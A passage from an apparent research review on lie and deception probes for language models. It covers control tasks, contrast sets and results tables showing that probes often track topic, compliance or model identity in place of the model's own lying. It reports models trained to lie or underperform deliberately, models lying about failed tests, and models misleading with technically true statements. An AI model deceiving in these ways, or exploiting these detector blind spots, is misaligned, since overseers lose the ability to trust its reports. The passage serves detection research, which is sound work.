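| Lie about a failed software test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When the probe fires on the summary of the trial, it is misfiring if its label is "the model is deceiving", but correct if its label is "deception is a topic here". Williams and colleagues make a related distinction between a proposition and a system's attitude to it. Believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, although both are about the house being on fire.

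Much of the training data for these probes does not separate cases where the model is deceiving from cases where it is reading about deception or reading false statements. In the standard instruction pairs, the word "deceptive" appears only in the prompts for the deceptive cases. Truth probes often learn from statements that the model reads but does not make. Anthropic researchers describe the hypothesis that detectors learn the wrong features because their training data contains lies that the model did not produce itself.

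*AgentDecept* replayed records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe detected falsification by the Gemini agents, but GLM-4.7-Flash was only processing their records. This may show that GLM-4.7-Flash represents deception in a text, which is useful for auditing, but it can't show that the probe would detect GLM-4.7-Flash's own deception.

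An SAE latent labelled "deception" may respond only to the topic of deception. To find out whether it also responds to lying itself, researchers would need to test it on honest answers about deception and on lies about neutral subjects, such as whether a file exists.

Role play is harder to classify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which a model plays an agent guarding secret documents and the President asks about a breach. Before denying the breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". The official label for this answer is "dishonest", but the model seems to have been writing a story. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always gave its real identity.

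In another test, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was much harder to persuade to drop this role. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake and a lie detector should not fire. Researchers have to decide which of these cases are lies before they can count false alarms.

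The same difficulty affects models that researchers train to lie as test cases. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that such models often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they write. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning gave evidence of a hidden belief. Their forum post *Did you lie* reports that detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie, but that every detector using activations or token probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie.

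A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. If a truth probe does not fire on these statements, it is working as labeled, and the mistake is treating it as a deception probe.

### Controls that separate the candidates

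A control task trains the same kind of probe on something else, such as randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns these equally well, its success with the real labels may come from its ability to memorise. Random labels can't rule out that a truth probe detects whether a statement is commonly believed, because that is a real property the activations may carry. Natarajan and colleagues used a more specific control, training probes on instructions to joke, play a role or protect privacy. The scores of these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes do not respond to just any unusual instruction.

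Matched contrast sets help show whether a probe is detecting the intended concept or something else, by holding the suspected alternative constant or setting it against the concept. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that look for deliberate underperformance in text written by language models. Because the detectors had learned to identify which model wrote the text, they caught 89 per cent of cases when the texts came from several models, but 2 per cent when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same one.

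von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied this approach to eight existing probes. They had three language models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character. They used only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, which removes honest mistakes from the test but also means that it can't show how the probes respond to them.

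At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three sets in which a rival property favours the false answer:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds another wrong answer more likely.
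- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them and the right one does not.

The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Here a high score means the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

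| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and deceptive characters | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
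| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compliance scores are far too low to be noise. A score of 0.11 means that the probe ranked the false answer that followed the prompt as more truthful in 89 per cent of comparisons. These probes could therefore plausibly be detecting whether an answer does what the prompt asks rather than whether it is true.

For the new probe, the researchers added training questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. In this data, obedience and likelihood go with falsehood, so the probe can't use either to identify true answers. This training was designed to produce perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood sets, so the probe's results with the characters are better evidence that it has learned something more general. Good scores on control sets still leave other explanations open. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect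 on all three control sets, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why training data sometimes cannot settle the matter. In his game, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a probe learns only from conversations with allies, "the true number" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label. With rivals they are opposites, so for any such probe

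$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{called for}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$$

For a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe scored 0.006 on the true number, and therefore 0.994 on the answer called for. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't mean the model had stopped representing the true number, as the label "truth" might suggest. The second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

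A probe's good results in the situation it was trained on don't show which meaning it has picked up. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Because the prompt states the number, even the successful probe could be detecting a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the number, but no model he tested deceived reliably in that version.

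A contrast set can separate rival interpretations of what a probe detects only if someone has thought of them and researchers can label examples that distinguish them. To separate "true" from "commonly believed", they could use popular misconceptions that the model rejects when asked plainly. But a claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" has no agreed label. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we would really like to know what a model believes about such claims.
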